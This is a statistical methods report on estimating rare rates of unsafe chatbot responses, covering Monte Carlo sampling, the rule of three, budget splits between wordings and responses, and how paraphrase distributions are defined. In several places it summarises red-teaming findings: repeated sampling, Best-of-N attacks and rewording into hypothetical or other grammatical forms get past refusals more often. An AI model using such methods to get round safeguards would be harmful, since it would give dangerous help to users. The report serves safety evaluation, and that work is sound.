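# Estimating very low rates of unsafe responses across paraphrases of a request

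## Why rates too small to observe matter

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. This training makes unsafe answers less frequent but does not eliminate them. A model may refuse the same text a thousand times and then answer it, or refuse nearly every phrasing of a request and answer a few. Measuring how often this happens is a problem in rare-event estimation, a part of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the probability that a bridge will fail in an earthquake. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, define a rare event as one with a probability below about one in a thousand. At such rates, a test of ordinary size will often contain no failures, and a count of zero fits a true rate of one in a hundred thousand about as well as one in a billion.

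In this report, a "request" is the underlying intent, which stays the same while the text varies, and a "wording" is one particular text that expresses it.

### Sampled responses and the judge

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. As Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model uses the text with that token added to compute the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the tokens are picked at random, two calls with identical text generally produce different responses, and a request that the model refuses on nearly every call can get an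 answer on another.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature $T$ and then converts the results to probabilities, so the odds between two tokens with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ are $e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$. If the odds favor a token that starts a refusal over one that starts an answer by 10,000 to 1 at temperature 1.0, they are the square of that, 100 million to 1, at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), and in principle the response never changes. A rate of unsafe responses therefore means little without the temperature at which it was measured. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt gave no harmful response at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

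Estimating the rate also requires a judge, which decides whether or not each response is unsafe. The judge may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier (often itself a language model) or a human moderator. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline answers, counts a different event and so gives a higher rate for the same model. Judges also make mistakes, which distort the estimate more when true failures are rarer.

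The per-wording rate, $e(x)$, is the probability that one sampled response to a wording $x$ will be labelled "unsafe", given a fixed temperature and judge. For some wordings it is large enough to show up quickly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds, and had a judge sort the responses into refusals, partial answers and compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of the prompts drew more than one label. Even at temperature 0, about 5 to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and noise in the judge. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled 100 responses per prompt at each temperature and counted failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0 and 7.6% at 1.0. Those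 figures pool prompts that nearly always fail with prompts that fail occasionally. A few dozen samples are enough to find rates of this size, but far too few to find rates several orders of magnitude lower.

### What scale does to a small rate

Evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). By its own count, OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). At billions of queries a day, a failure that testers have almost no chance of seeing can be routine.

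At a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ and a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is $10^6 \times 10^{-6} = 1$ per day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, but its footnote treats the expected number as the probability of at least one failure. The two are nearly equal only when the expected number is far below one. Here the probability of at least one failure in a day is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%. Over a week, the expected number is seven, and the probability of no failures is below 0.1%. Yet a pre-release test of 1,000 queries would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a failure.

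The million queries in this calculation must all be of the kind the rate applies to. Most people who write to an assistant are not asking for anything harmful, so only a fraction of total traffic counts, and outsiders rarely know that fraction. Whether one failure a day is tolerable also depends on what the failure is. An insulting reply is a nuisance at that frequency. For the most dangerous information, as Jones and colleagues note, a single failure could be catastrophic, so one would want to rule out even very small rates.

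One person can also send enough requests to get a rare unsafe response. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's refusals) that looks ineffective after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in real use.

### Ten thousand responses to the same text

Angell and colleagues measured how much testing with a single response misses. They gave five open-weight chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, using only the original wording of each request and no jailbreaks. They first took one greedy response per request, then sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0. StrongREJECT's trained judge scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful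 response.

| Target model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the count rises from one request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the greedy test but differ by ten points when the tester draws more responses, so even the ranking of models can depend on how many responses the tester draws.

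The two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of tries, so part of the gap comes from the change from greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, to sampling at temperature 1.0. A single response sampled at temperature 1.0 would have been a cleaner baseline. Errors by the judge could also inflate the right-hand column. A judge that wrongly flagged two in every 100,000 responses would, over 10,000 tries per request, mark about 18% of requests as failures even if the model never failed. That is as large as the whole Olmo figure, though the experiment doesn't show that false alarms produced it. The right-hand column also doesn't measure how often each request gets a harmful response, since it counts a request the same way whether one response in 10,000 was harmful or 5,000 were.

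Much of the finding holds despite these reservations. The judge would have to be much less accurate to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. The wording never changed, so the spread comes only from the sampling of responses. All five models are small, and the percentages should not be applied to large commercial assistants.

### Plain Monte Carlo

The obvious way to measure a rate is to draw ordinary samples and report the fraction that are unsafe. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation; "plain" Monte Carlo distinguishes it from the refinements. The quantity it targets here is the average rate, $\mu$: the probability of an unsafe response when each trial first draws a wording from some stated distribution over wordings and then samples one response to it. If $h_i$ is 1 when the judge labels the $i$-th response unsafe and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ independent trials is

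$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i .$$

The observed fraction of unsafe responses has mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. For a single fixed wording, the same formulas hold with $e(x)$ in place of $\mu$.

With a tiny probability the absolute error is a poor guide. An estimate of zero for a true rate of $10^{-5}$ is off by only 0.00001, and yet it misses everything one wanted to know. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) makes this argument for measuring error against the size of the probability itself. Dividing the standard deviation of $\hat\mu$ by $\mu$ gives the relative error,

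$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}} .$$

The product $n\mu$ is the expected number of failures in the sample, so precision depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of safe responses. The relative error is about 10% with 100 failures and about 50% with four.

Now suppose the true rate is $10^{-5}$ and the tester wants it to within 10%. Solving for $n$ gives

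$$n = \frac{1}{\mu\,\delta^2} = \frac{1}{10^{-5} \times 0.1^2} = 10^7 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the relative error. Ten million responses, each of which the model must generate and the judge must read, is about three times the 3.13 million that Angell and colleagues drew from each model for their whole set of requests. Their 10,000 samples per request would contain one expected failure at a rate of $10^{-4}$, for a relative error of about 100%. At $10^{-5}$ they would contain no failure nine times out of ten.

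Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of plain Monte Carlo does not depend on the number of dimensions of the problem or on the shape of the region where failures lie. This is an advantage for text, where nobody knows the shape of the region that produces unsafe responses. The method also requires only the target model's responses, so outside testers can use it without access to the weights. Researchers still use it as the standard for checking faster methods, at rates high enough to estimate with a practical number of samples.

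### What a clean test leaves open

When $n$ trials produce no failure, plain Monte Carlo returns an estimate of zero and its usual error formula breaks down. There is still something to learn. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Ask which rates would make such a clean run less than 5% probable. The boundary lies where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 .$$

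For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the boundary is $p \approx 3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. If $n$ trials produce no failures, any rate up to about $3/n$ is still possible at 95% confidence. Exact binomial intervals apply the same reasoning to tests that did find failures.

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations with no complications. They warned that a complication absent from a series may still happen. The rule's 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a sample of $n$ with no events would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below $3/n$ also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

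In the experiment above, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful response to about a quarter of the requests, even after 10,000 responses to each. By the rule, each of those requests could still have a rate of up to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, or 300 harmful responses per million queries. Lowering that limit to $10^{-6}$ would take three million responses to a single wording, none of them harmful.

Ordinary benchmarks are far smaller. Kaur considers a test with no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6%. But the result barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Kaur finds that it is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, and this likelihood ratio gets closer to 1 as the rates shrink. More common failures need fewer prompts to detect. At a rate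 of one in 100, Kaur calculates, requiring no failures on 299 prompts keeps the chance of a false pass below 5%.

The rule needs an exact count of zero and a known number of independent trials, which published results do not always provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported "0%" without a denominator or a rounding convention does not establish that the count was zero. Trying 500 different, randomly drawn requests once each can bound the average rate over the population they came from, but it does not put the same bound on the rate for any one request.

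### Wording and response

Whether a request gets an unsafe response thus depends on chance in two ways, through the wording the user chooses and the response the model samples. Angell and colleagues treat these as two axes of evaluation and observe that most existing work varies the wording and samples only one or a few responses per input. Their own repeated-sampling experiment varies only the response.

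Two requests can have the same average rate of unsafe responses but pose different risks. Suppose every wording of one request gets an unsafe response once in 100,000 tries, while for another request, one wording in 100,000 gets an unsafe response every time and the rest never do. Both average $10^{-5}$. In the first case, anyone patient enough can get an unsafe response by repeating the same question. In the second, repetition is useless for almost everyone, but whoever finds a wording that works can share it, and it will work for anyone who uses it. A test that draws a million responses to one wording would detect the risk in the first case and almost certainly miss it in the second.

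Several kinds of estimator are meant to improve on plain Monte Carlo. Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the substitute. Some methods work over the inputs instead, either by searching for texts that make the model fail or by modelling its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a response. Splitting means writing a very small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities and estimating each in turn. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest per-wording rates in a modest sample to project how high the rates would climb among many more wordings. Bounding methods put a limit on the true rate. For instance, Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses to one prompt and add up their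 probabilities, and this sum can never exceed the true rate for that prompt.

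## Which probability is being estimated

"The rate of unsafe responses" can mean at least five different quantities, which can differ by factors of thousands for the same model and request. All of them depend on $e(x)$, the rate of unsafe responses to a single wording $x$. Most also need a reference distribution, $D$, which gives the probability of each wording. A tester might base $D$ on messages from real users or on the output of a program that rewrites the request, and that choice changes the result.

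An invented example can help distinguish the quantities. A request has 10,000 wordings, all equally likely under $D$. Of these, 9,990 have a rate of $10^{-7}$, nine have a rate of $10^{-3}$, and one has a rate of 0.2. Draws from $D$ are independent, so the same wording can come up twice.

### Five quantities

The per-wording rate, $e(x)$, is the probability that a single wording, $x$, produces an unsafe response. Angell and colleagues call it query risk, and Jones and colleagues call it elicitation probability. In the example, its median is $10^{-7}$, and a tester who picks one wording at random and tests it exhaustively will get that figure 999 times in 1,000.

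The average rate is the mean of $e(x)$ over the reference distribution:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[e(x)] = \frac{9{,}990 \times 10^{-7} + 9 \times 10^{-3} + 0.2}{10{,}000} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The mean is 210 times the median. The worst wording accounts for 95% of the mean, the nine intermediate wordings for about 4%, and the other 9,990 combined for less than 0.5%.

The other three quantities come from Jones and colleagues, who defined them to describe the risk of deploying a model. Their definitions cover queries of any kind, but they work equally well for wordings of one request. What they call behavior frequency is the share of wordings whose rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

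$$F(\tau) = \Pr_{x\sim D}(e(x) > \tau).$$

This measure counts wordings that fail routinely and leaves out those that fail only rarely. In the example, it is one in 1,000 for a threshold of $10^{-4}$, one in 10,000 for a threshold of 0.1, and zero for a threshold of 0.5, so the figure can't be interpreted without the threshold.

The worst-wording rate (their "worst-query risk") is the largest rate among $n$ wordings drawn from $D$:

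$$W_n = \max_{1 \le i \le n} e(x_i).$$

The highest rate of unsafe responses among $n$ randomly drawn wordings tends to rise with $n$, and it varies with which wordings are drawn. Suppose the rate is 0.2 for 1 in 10,000 wordings, $10^{-3}$ for 9 in 10,000 and $10^{-7}$ for the rest. With 1,000 draws, the highest rate is 0.2 in 9.5% of samples, $10^{-3}$ in 53.7% and $10^{-7}$ in 36.8%. Jones and colleagues forecast it using the rate that only the top $1/n$ of wordings reach, which in this example is $10^{-3}$ at $n = 1{,}000$ and 0.2 at $n = 10{,}000$.

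Finally, aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unsafe response when $n$ wordings each get one response:

$$A_n = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - e(x_i)\bigr).$$

Averaged over independent draws of the $n$ wordings from $D$, the probability of at least one unsafe response is $1-(1-\mu)^n$, which depends on $D$ only through the average rate $\mu$. For 10,000 uses of the example request, this probability is 19%.

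That calculation assumes a fresh wording for every use. If a user instead draws one wording and sends it 10,000 times, the chance of a failure is only about 0.2%, because the user will almost certainly have drawn a wording with a rate of $10^{-7}$. Intermediate cases need a slightly more general formula. With $N$ wordings and $M$ responses to each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[(1-e(x))^M\bigr]\Bigr)^N .$$

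A hundred wordings with a hundred responses each give 1.9%. All three cases total 10,000 responses, but the results span two orders of magnitude. For this reason, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that try many altered copies of a prompt (which need not be paraphrases), keeps the two counts separate in its notation. "At least one failure in 10,000 attempts" is ambiguous without the number of attempts that used new text.

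The same ambiguity arises between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes attacks that pick a new harmful request each time from repeated attacks on one request. It models how the success probability varies across requests with a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Under that model, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail shrinks exponentially in $n$ when each attempt picks a new request, but only as a power of $n$ when all attempts target the same one, because some requests are very hard to break.

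The choice of quantity also changes the result on real data. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested 370 requests on five models, using five surface forms. The share of requests with an unsafe answer to at least one form was 1.3 to 2.2 times the share for the standard wording alone. It was also 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points above the share for the worst single form, because different requests failed under different forms. All these rates are far too high to count as rare. The attack success rates that red teams report are similar to the share for at least one form, since they usually count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds.

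### What a test of 1,000 wordings would report

If a tester drew 1,000 of the example's wordings and could measure each one's rate exactly, the sample would still miss the worst wording nine times in ten. In those tests, the measured rates average about $10^{-6}$, roughly 20 times too low. In most of the remaining tests, the worst wording comes up once and the average is about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its mean over many repeated tests is exactly $\mu$, but hardly any single test gives an estimate near $\mu$.

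The error bars would not reveal the underestimate either. A sample with one wording at $10^{-3}$ and 999 at $10^{-7}$ has a mean of $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and a standard error of about $10^{-6}$. The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, ends near $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about a seventh of the true average. The sample looks fairly uniform because it lacks the riskiest wording. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues that such intervals, which rest on the central limit theorem, fail on small benchmarks. Here even 1,000 data points are too few, because nearly all the risk comes from one wording in 10,000.

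### Sampled and deterministic decoding

At temperature 0 each wording has, in principle, one fixed response, so $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The average rate is then the share of wordings that fail, which is also the share whose $e(x)$ exceeds any given threshold between 0 and 1. The worst-wording rate is 1 if any wording in the sample fails. Sending the same text again gives the tester no new information.

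Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, work in this setting, where all the randomness is in the input. They estimate the probability that a random input makes a small transformer rank a chosen token first, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Their inputs are strings of independently drawn tokens, which are very unlike paraphrases of a request.

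Deterministic decoding (temperature 0) is simpler to analyse, but it does not measure the rate of unsafe responses at ordinary temperatures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In the paper's example of a true/false question answered with one token, temperature 0 rounds a probability above one half up to 1 and a probability below one half down to 0. If refusals worked like this, the probability of an unsafe response would round to 0 for all 10,000 wordings in the example, and the measured average rate would be zero even though users at ordinary temperatures would still get unsafe responses. Rounding can also raise an average, as in another of Miller's examples, where the mean score rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Full responses contain many tokens and do not follow the rounding rule exactly, so a test at temperature 0 could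 overestimate or underestimate the rate.

In practice, greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable either. Some labels changed between Larsen's repeated runs at temperature 0. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests encoded prompts rather than paraphrases, found that only 12 to 58% of greedy responses were identical from run to run, and that the verdict changed in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases. It traces the changes to how the hardware batches requests, which alters the rounding of sums and occasionally changes the top token. Verdict changes at that rate are hundreds of times more frequent than unsafe responses at a failure rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

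### Dividing a budget between wordings and responses

With sampled decoding, a tester who can afford a certain number of responses has to decide how many wordings to spread them over. Let the tester draw $m$ wordings and sample $k$ responses to each, and let $h_{ij}$ be the judge's label, 1 or 0, for response $j$ to wording $i$. The estimate of the average rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat e_i, \qquad \hat e_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{ij}.$$

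For a given wording, $\hat e_i$ is a plain Monte Carlo estimate with variance $e(x_i)(1-e(x_i))/k$. The rate $e(x_i)$ also varies from one drawn wording to the next. The law of total variance adds the two contributions, and averaging over $m$ independent wordings divides the sum by $m$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{mk}, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \mathrm{Var}(e(x)), \quad \sigma_W^2 = \mathbb{E}[e(x)(1-e(x))].$$

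Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance within a wording. Miller gives the same split for benchmark questions. Ishbulatov (2026), in *Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, proves the split for market simulations that draw a population of traders and then run that population several times. For unsafe responses the two variances sum to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so with $k=1$ the formula reduces to that of plain Monte Carlo.

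Now fix the total number of responses at $T = mk$. The variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{k\,\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}{T},$$

and increasing $k$ can only make it larger. If new wordings cost nothing, the best plan is one response per wording. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different average over prompts and responses. In the example, $\sigma_B^2 \approx 4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ and $\sigma_W^2 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-5}$, so a million responses give the following errors.

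| Wordings ($m$) | Responses per wording ($k$) | Standard error as a share of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 302% |

Nobody can list every wording of a real request, but if a tester could list all 10,000 wordings here, sending each one exactly 100 times would lower the error slightly, to about 20%, because the choice of wordings would no longer be random.

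Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new prompt variants.

New wordings do cost something, though. A rewriter has to produce them, and someone may have to check that each still expresses the same request. Let $c_1$ be the cost of a wording and $c_2$ the cost of sampling and judging one response. For a total budget $C = m(c_1 + c_2 k)$, the variance is

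$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{k}\right)(c_1 + c_2 k),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}} .$$

Survey statisticians have long used this rule. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) takes it from William Cochran. In those surveys, interviewers must travel to a district before they can talk to anyone there, and the best number of interviews per district is about 20. In the example, $k^*$ is about 2 when a wording costs as much as a response and about 21 when it costs a hundred times as much. In the second case, with a budget equal to the cost of a million responses, moving from one response per wording to 21 lowers the relative error from 219% to 115%. If all wordings had the same rate, $\sigma_B^2$ would be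 zero and there would be no reason to use a second wording.

The tester doesn't know the variances that determine $k^*$. Testers normally estimate them from a small pilot, but in the example a pilot of 1,000 wordings would usually miss the worst one. Even if the pilot measured every other wording's rate exactly, the tester would typically estimate $\sigma_B^2$ thousands of times too low and calculate that about 33 responses per wording were needed, when 2 would be best. The tester would then spend money on repeats that should have gone to finding new wordings.

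A related method has the same weakness. For a fixed list of questions, *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends sampling each question a few times, estimating how much its results vary, and dividing the remaining samples in proportion to that variability (Neyman allocation). A wording with a failure rate of $10^{-3}$ has a 99% chance of showing no failures in its first ten samples. Its estimated variability is then zero, so it gets no more samples.

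### Thresholds and maxima

The case for one response per wording applies only to the average. Noise in the individual $\hat e_i$ cancels out in an average, but not in the share of wordings above a threshold or in the worst-wording rate. With $k=1$, every $\hat e_i$ is 0 or 1, so the estimated share of wordings above 0.1 is the observed fraction of failures. In the example, that fraction averages $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$, while the true share is $10^{-4}$. A single try misses the wording with a failure rate of 0.2 four times out of five.

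Moderate values of $k$ cause a different problem, because the estimates are too coarse to represent low rates. With 100 responses, a wording whose true rate is $10^{-3}$ has an estimated rate of zero about 90% of the time and 0.01 or more otherwise. Taking the maximum over many wordings selects those that happened to fail, so a sample without the worst wording will give an estimated worst-wording rate of either zero or at least ten times the true rate.

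Financial analysts face the same problem when they estimate how often a portfolio's expected loss in a random scenario exceeds a limit. They draw scenarios, then simulate several outcomes within each, a method called nested simulation. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives the standard estimator's bias as proportional to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of outcomes simulated per scenario. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) reports that, as the budget $\Gamma$ grows, the best split increases the number of scenarios as $\Gamma^{2/3}$ and the number of outcomes per scenario as $\Gamma^{1/3}$. The mean squared error then falls as $\Gamma^{-2/3}$, compared with $\Gamma^{-1}$ for a plain average. For paraphrases, a budget 1,000 times larger would allow ten times as many responses per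 wording and make the mean squared error 100 times smaller. These results assume that the quantity compared with the threshold varies smoothly across scenarios, which might not be true of refusal rates.

To measure rates by repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues used 100 responses per query, or 500 for topics where fewer than ten queries had produced a failure. The smallest nonzero rate measurable with 500 responses is 0.002. They suggest saving effort by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst, which makes sense for estimating a maximum but would need care for estimating an average.

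### Many wordings of few requests

Wordings of a single request drawn independently from $D$ are independent trials, but they are not independent when a tester pools several requests to draw conclusions about harmful requests in general. Wordings of the same request share a topic and an intent, so if one gets an unsafe answer, the others are more likely to get one too, and 25 rewordings of each of 300 requests do not amount to 7,500 independent observations.

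The variance formula above applies again, with requests in the role of wordings and wordings in the role of responses. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between results for two wordings of the same request, and $b$ the number of wordings per request. Compared with independent observations, the variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (b-1)\rho,$$

which survey statisticians call the design effect. With 25 wordings per request and $\rho = 0.1$, it is 3.4, and the 7,500 results are worth about 2,200 independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth 577, and with $\rho = 1$ only 300. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses the biologists' term "pseudoreplication" for treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent.

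Miller measured the effect of this grouping on several benchmarks of ability. MGSM, which poses 250 mathematics problems in each of ten languages, is the closest to rewording. Its standard errors were 1.88 times the naive ones once the grouping was accounted for. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. The correlation for refusals may differ, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero.

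Whether the grouping matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Likewise, if a tester uses 300 requests, the choice of requests adds uncertainty only if the tester wants to generalise beyond them.

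Suppose a test uses 300 randomly chosen requests, each in 25 wordings with one response per wording, and finds no failures. If each request counts as one trial, the rule of three gives a safe upper limit of $3/300$, or 1%, on the failure rate for harmful requests in general. Counting every response as a separate trial would lower the limit to $3/7{,}500$, or 0.04%, but the rule does not justify this because responses to different wordings of the same request may be correlated. A limit below 1% may well be correct, but the strength of that correlation cannot be estimated from a test without failures.

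*GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that grouped standard errors need about 50 groups. When failures are rare, nearly all of them may come from a handful of requests, even if the test includes hundreds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. Results can also be correlated across requests. If a tester applies the same 25 rewriting templates to 300 requests, one template that tends to break refusals will affect all 300, and adding more requests won't average that out. Messing's variance formula has a separate term for shared variants such as these templates, and that term shrinks only as the number of variants grows.

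Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, then randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. Their formula for predicting the worst rate in deployment treats the queries as independent draws. Because they split individual queries at random, almost every request has wordings on both sides, with about seven or eight in the evaluation set. The good agreement they report is therefore evidence about new wordings of requests already represented in the evaluation set. Testing predictions for new requests would have required keeping all 25 wordings of each request on the same side of the split.

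## What counts as a rewording, and how much wording changes the rate

A tester defines the reference distribution, $D$, by choosing a rewriter, which is the model or procedure that produces new wordings, and a rule for deciding which texts still express the same request. There is no single correct $D$, and two careful testers who choose differently can get very different rates for the same model and request.

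### Why paraphrases have no natural distribution

The set of paraphrases of a request has no fixed boundary. For example, no fact about English settles whether a request reframed as a hypothetical is a paraphrase of the original. Someone has to state a rule, and different rules give different sets.

Even with an agreed rule for what counts as a rewording, the wordings can't all be equally likely. There are infinitely many, since one can always add another clause that leaves the request unchanged, so equal probabilities would add up to either 0 or infinity instead of 1. A limit on length would make equal probabilities possible. But the number of wordings grows roughly exponentially with length, so nearly all the probability would go to wordings close to the limit, whereas most people ask for things in a sentence or two.

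The probabilities therefore have to come from some process that produces text, such as a population of users, a translation program or a language model with a particular instruction, and these processes favor different wordings. Restricting the test to a closed set doesn't remove the choice of process. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) builds safety-test prompts by adding up to three devices, from a list of 397, to a harmful request. Choosing three gives about ten million combinations per request. Nobody can test them all, so the sample depends on the procedure that picked it. Here the procedure searches for prompts that a model passes about half the time. The devices change far more than the wording, but the same difficulty would arise with paraphrases.

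The last premise is that $e(x)$ differs from wording to wording. If it didn't, every distribution would give the same average. In the earlier example of 10,000 wordings, the average rate is $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ when all wordings are equally likely. The correct average would be about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a rewriter that produced the worst wording ten times as often, and about $10^{-6}$ for one that never produced it.

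The distribution of real users' wordings is the relevant one for predicting failures in deployment. But people write differently to a coding assistant than to a companion app, the mix of users changes after release, and a wording that gets an unsafe response spreads once people share it. A tester who uses this distribution is therefore still choosing a population and a period. Defining the highest rate over all permitted wordings requires only a rule for which wordings are permitted, not their probabilities, but random sampling can't be relied on to find that rate.

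### Deciding whether the request is the same

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tests 23 models on benchmarks of ability rather than safety, requires a rewrite to keep the truth-conditional meaning of the original, so that both are true in the same circumstances. This definition suits statements better than instructions, which are neither true nor false. A workable substitute for instructions is to treat two wordings as the same request if the same answers would satisfy a person who wrote either one.

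A politer version of a request clearly counts as a rewording, since "please" doesn't change what a good answer contains. Changes of grammar usually count too, though a change of tense or mood can shift what is being asked. Grammatical changes can still have a large effect on a model's responses. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests into seven other grammatical forms, then sampled ten responses to each version from each of 16 models. The share of requests that got at least one unsafe response in ten tries was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the worst form than for the original, depending on the model.

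A translation also counts as a rewording if we ignore the language of the answer. Whether it belongs in the test depends on $D$. If only English speakers use a product, a Chinese wording has a probability near zero under $D$, however faithful the translation.

Hypothetical framings are harder to classify. Some ask for the same instructions under a thin pretext, while others turn the request into an abstract question that a general discussion would answer. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the study of five surface forms, used a judge model to check whether each rewrite kept the original's intent. The judge rated the intent as intact in 82.4% of the indirect framings and 92 to 94% of the other rewrites.

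The choice of rule matters most when a rewrite adds detail. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, changed one feature of a request at a time and sent both versions to eight models. The refusal rate rose from 55% to 63% when the request included the requester's motive, and from 49% to 65% when it included the facts that the finished document would hide. The requester would want the same document either way, so both rewrites count as paraphrases under the same-answers rule, even though they give the model more information. A stricter rule, under which a paraphrase may add nothing, would exclude both.

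They also turned instructions to do something into questions about whether doing it would be acceptable, and refusals rose from 52% to 88%. Under the same-answers rule, these are clearly two different requests, because an opinion satisfies the question but not the instruction, which calls for a finished document. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, since a reply that only says the act is wrong gives no help with it and could be counted as a refusal.

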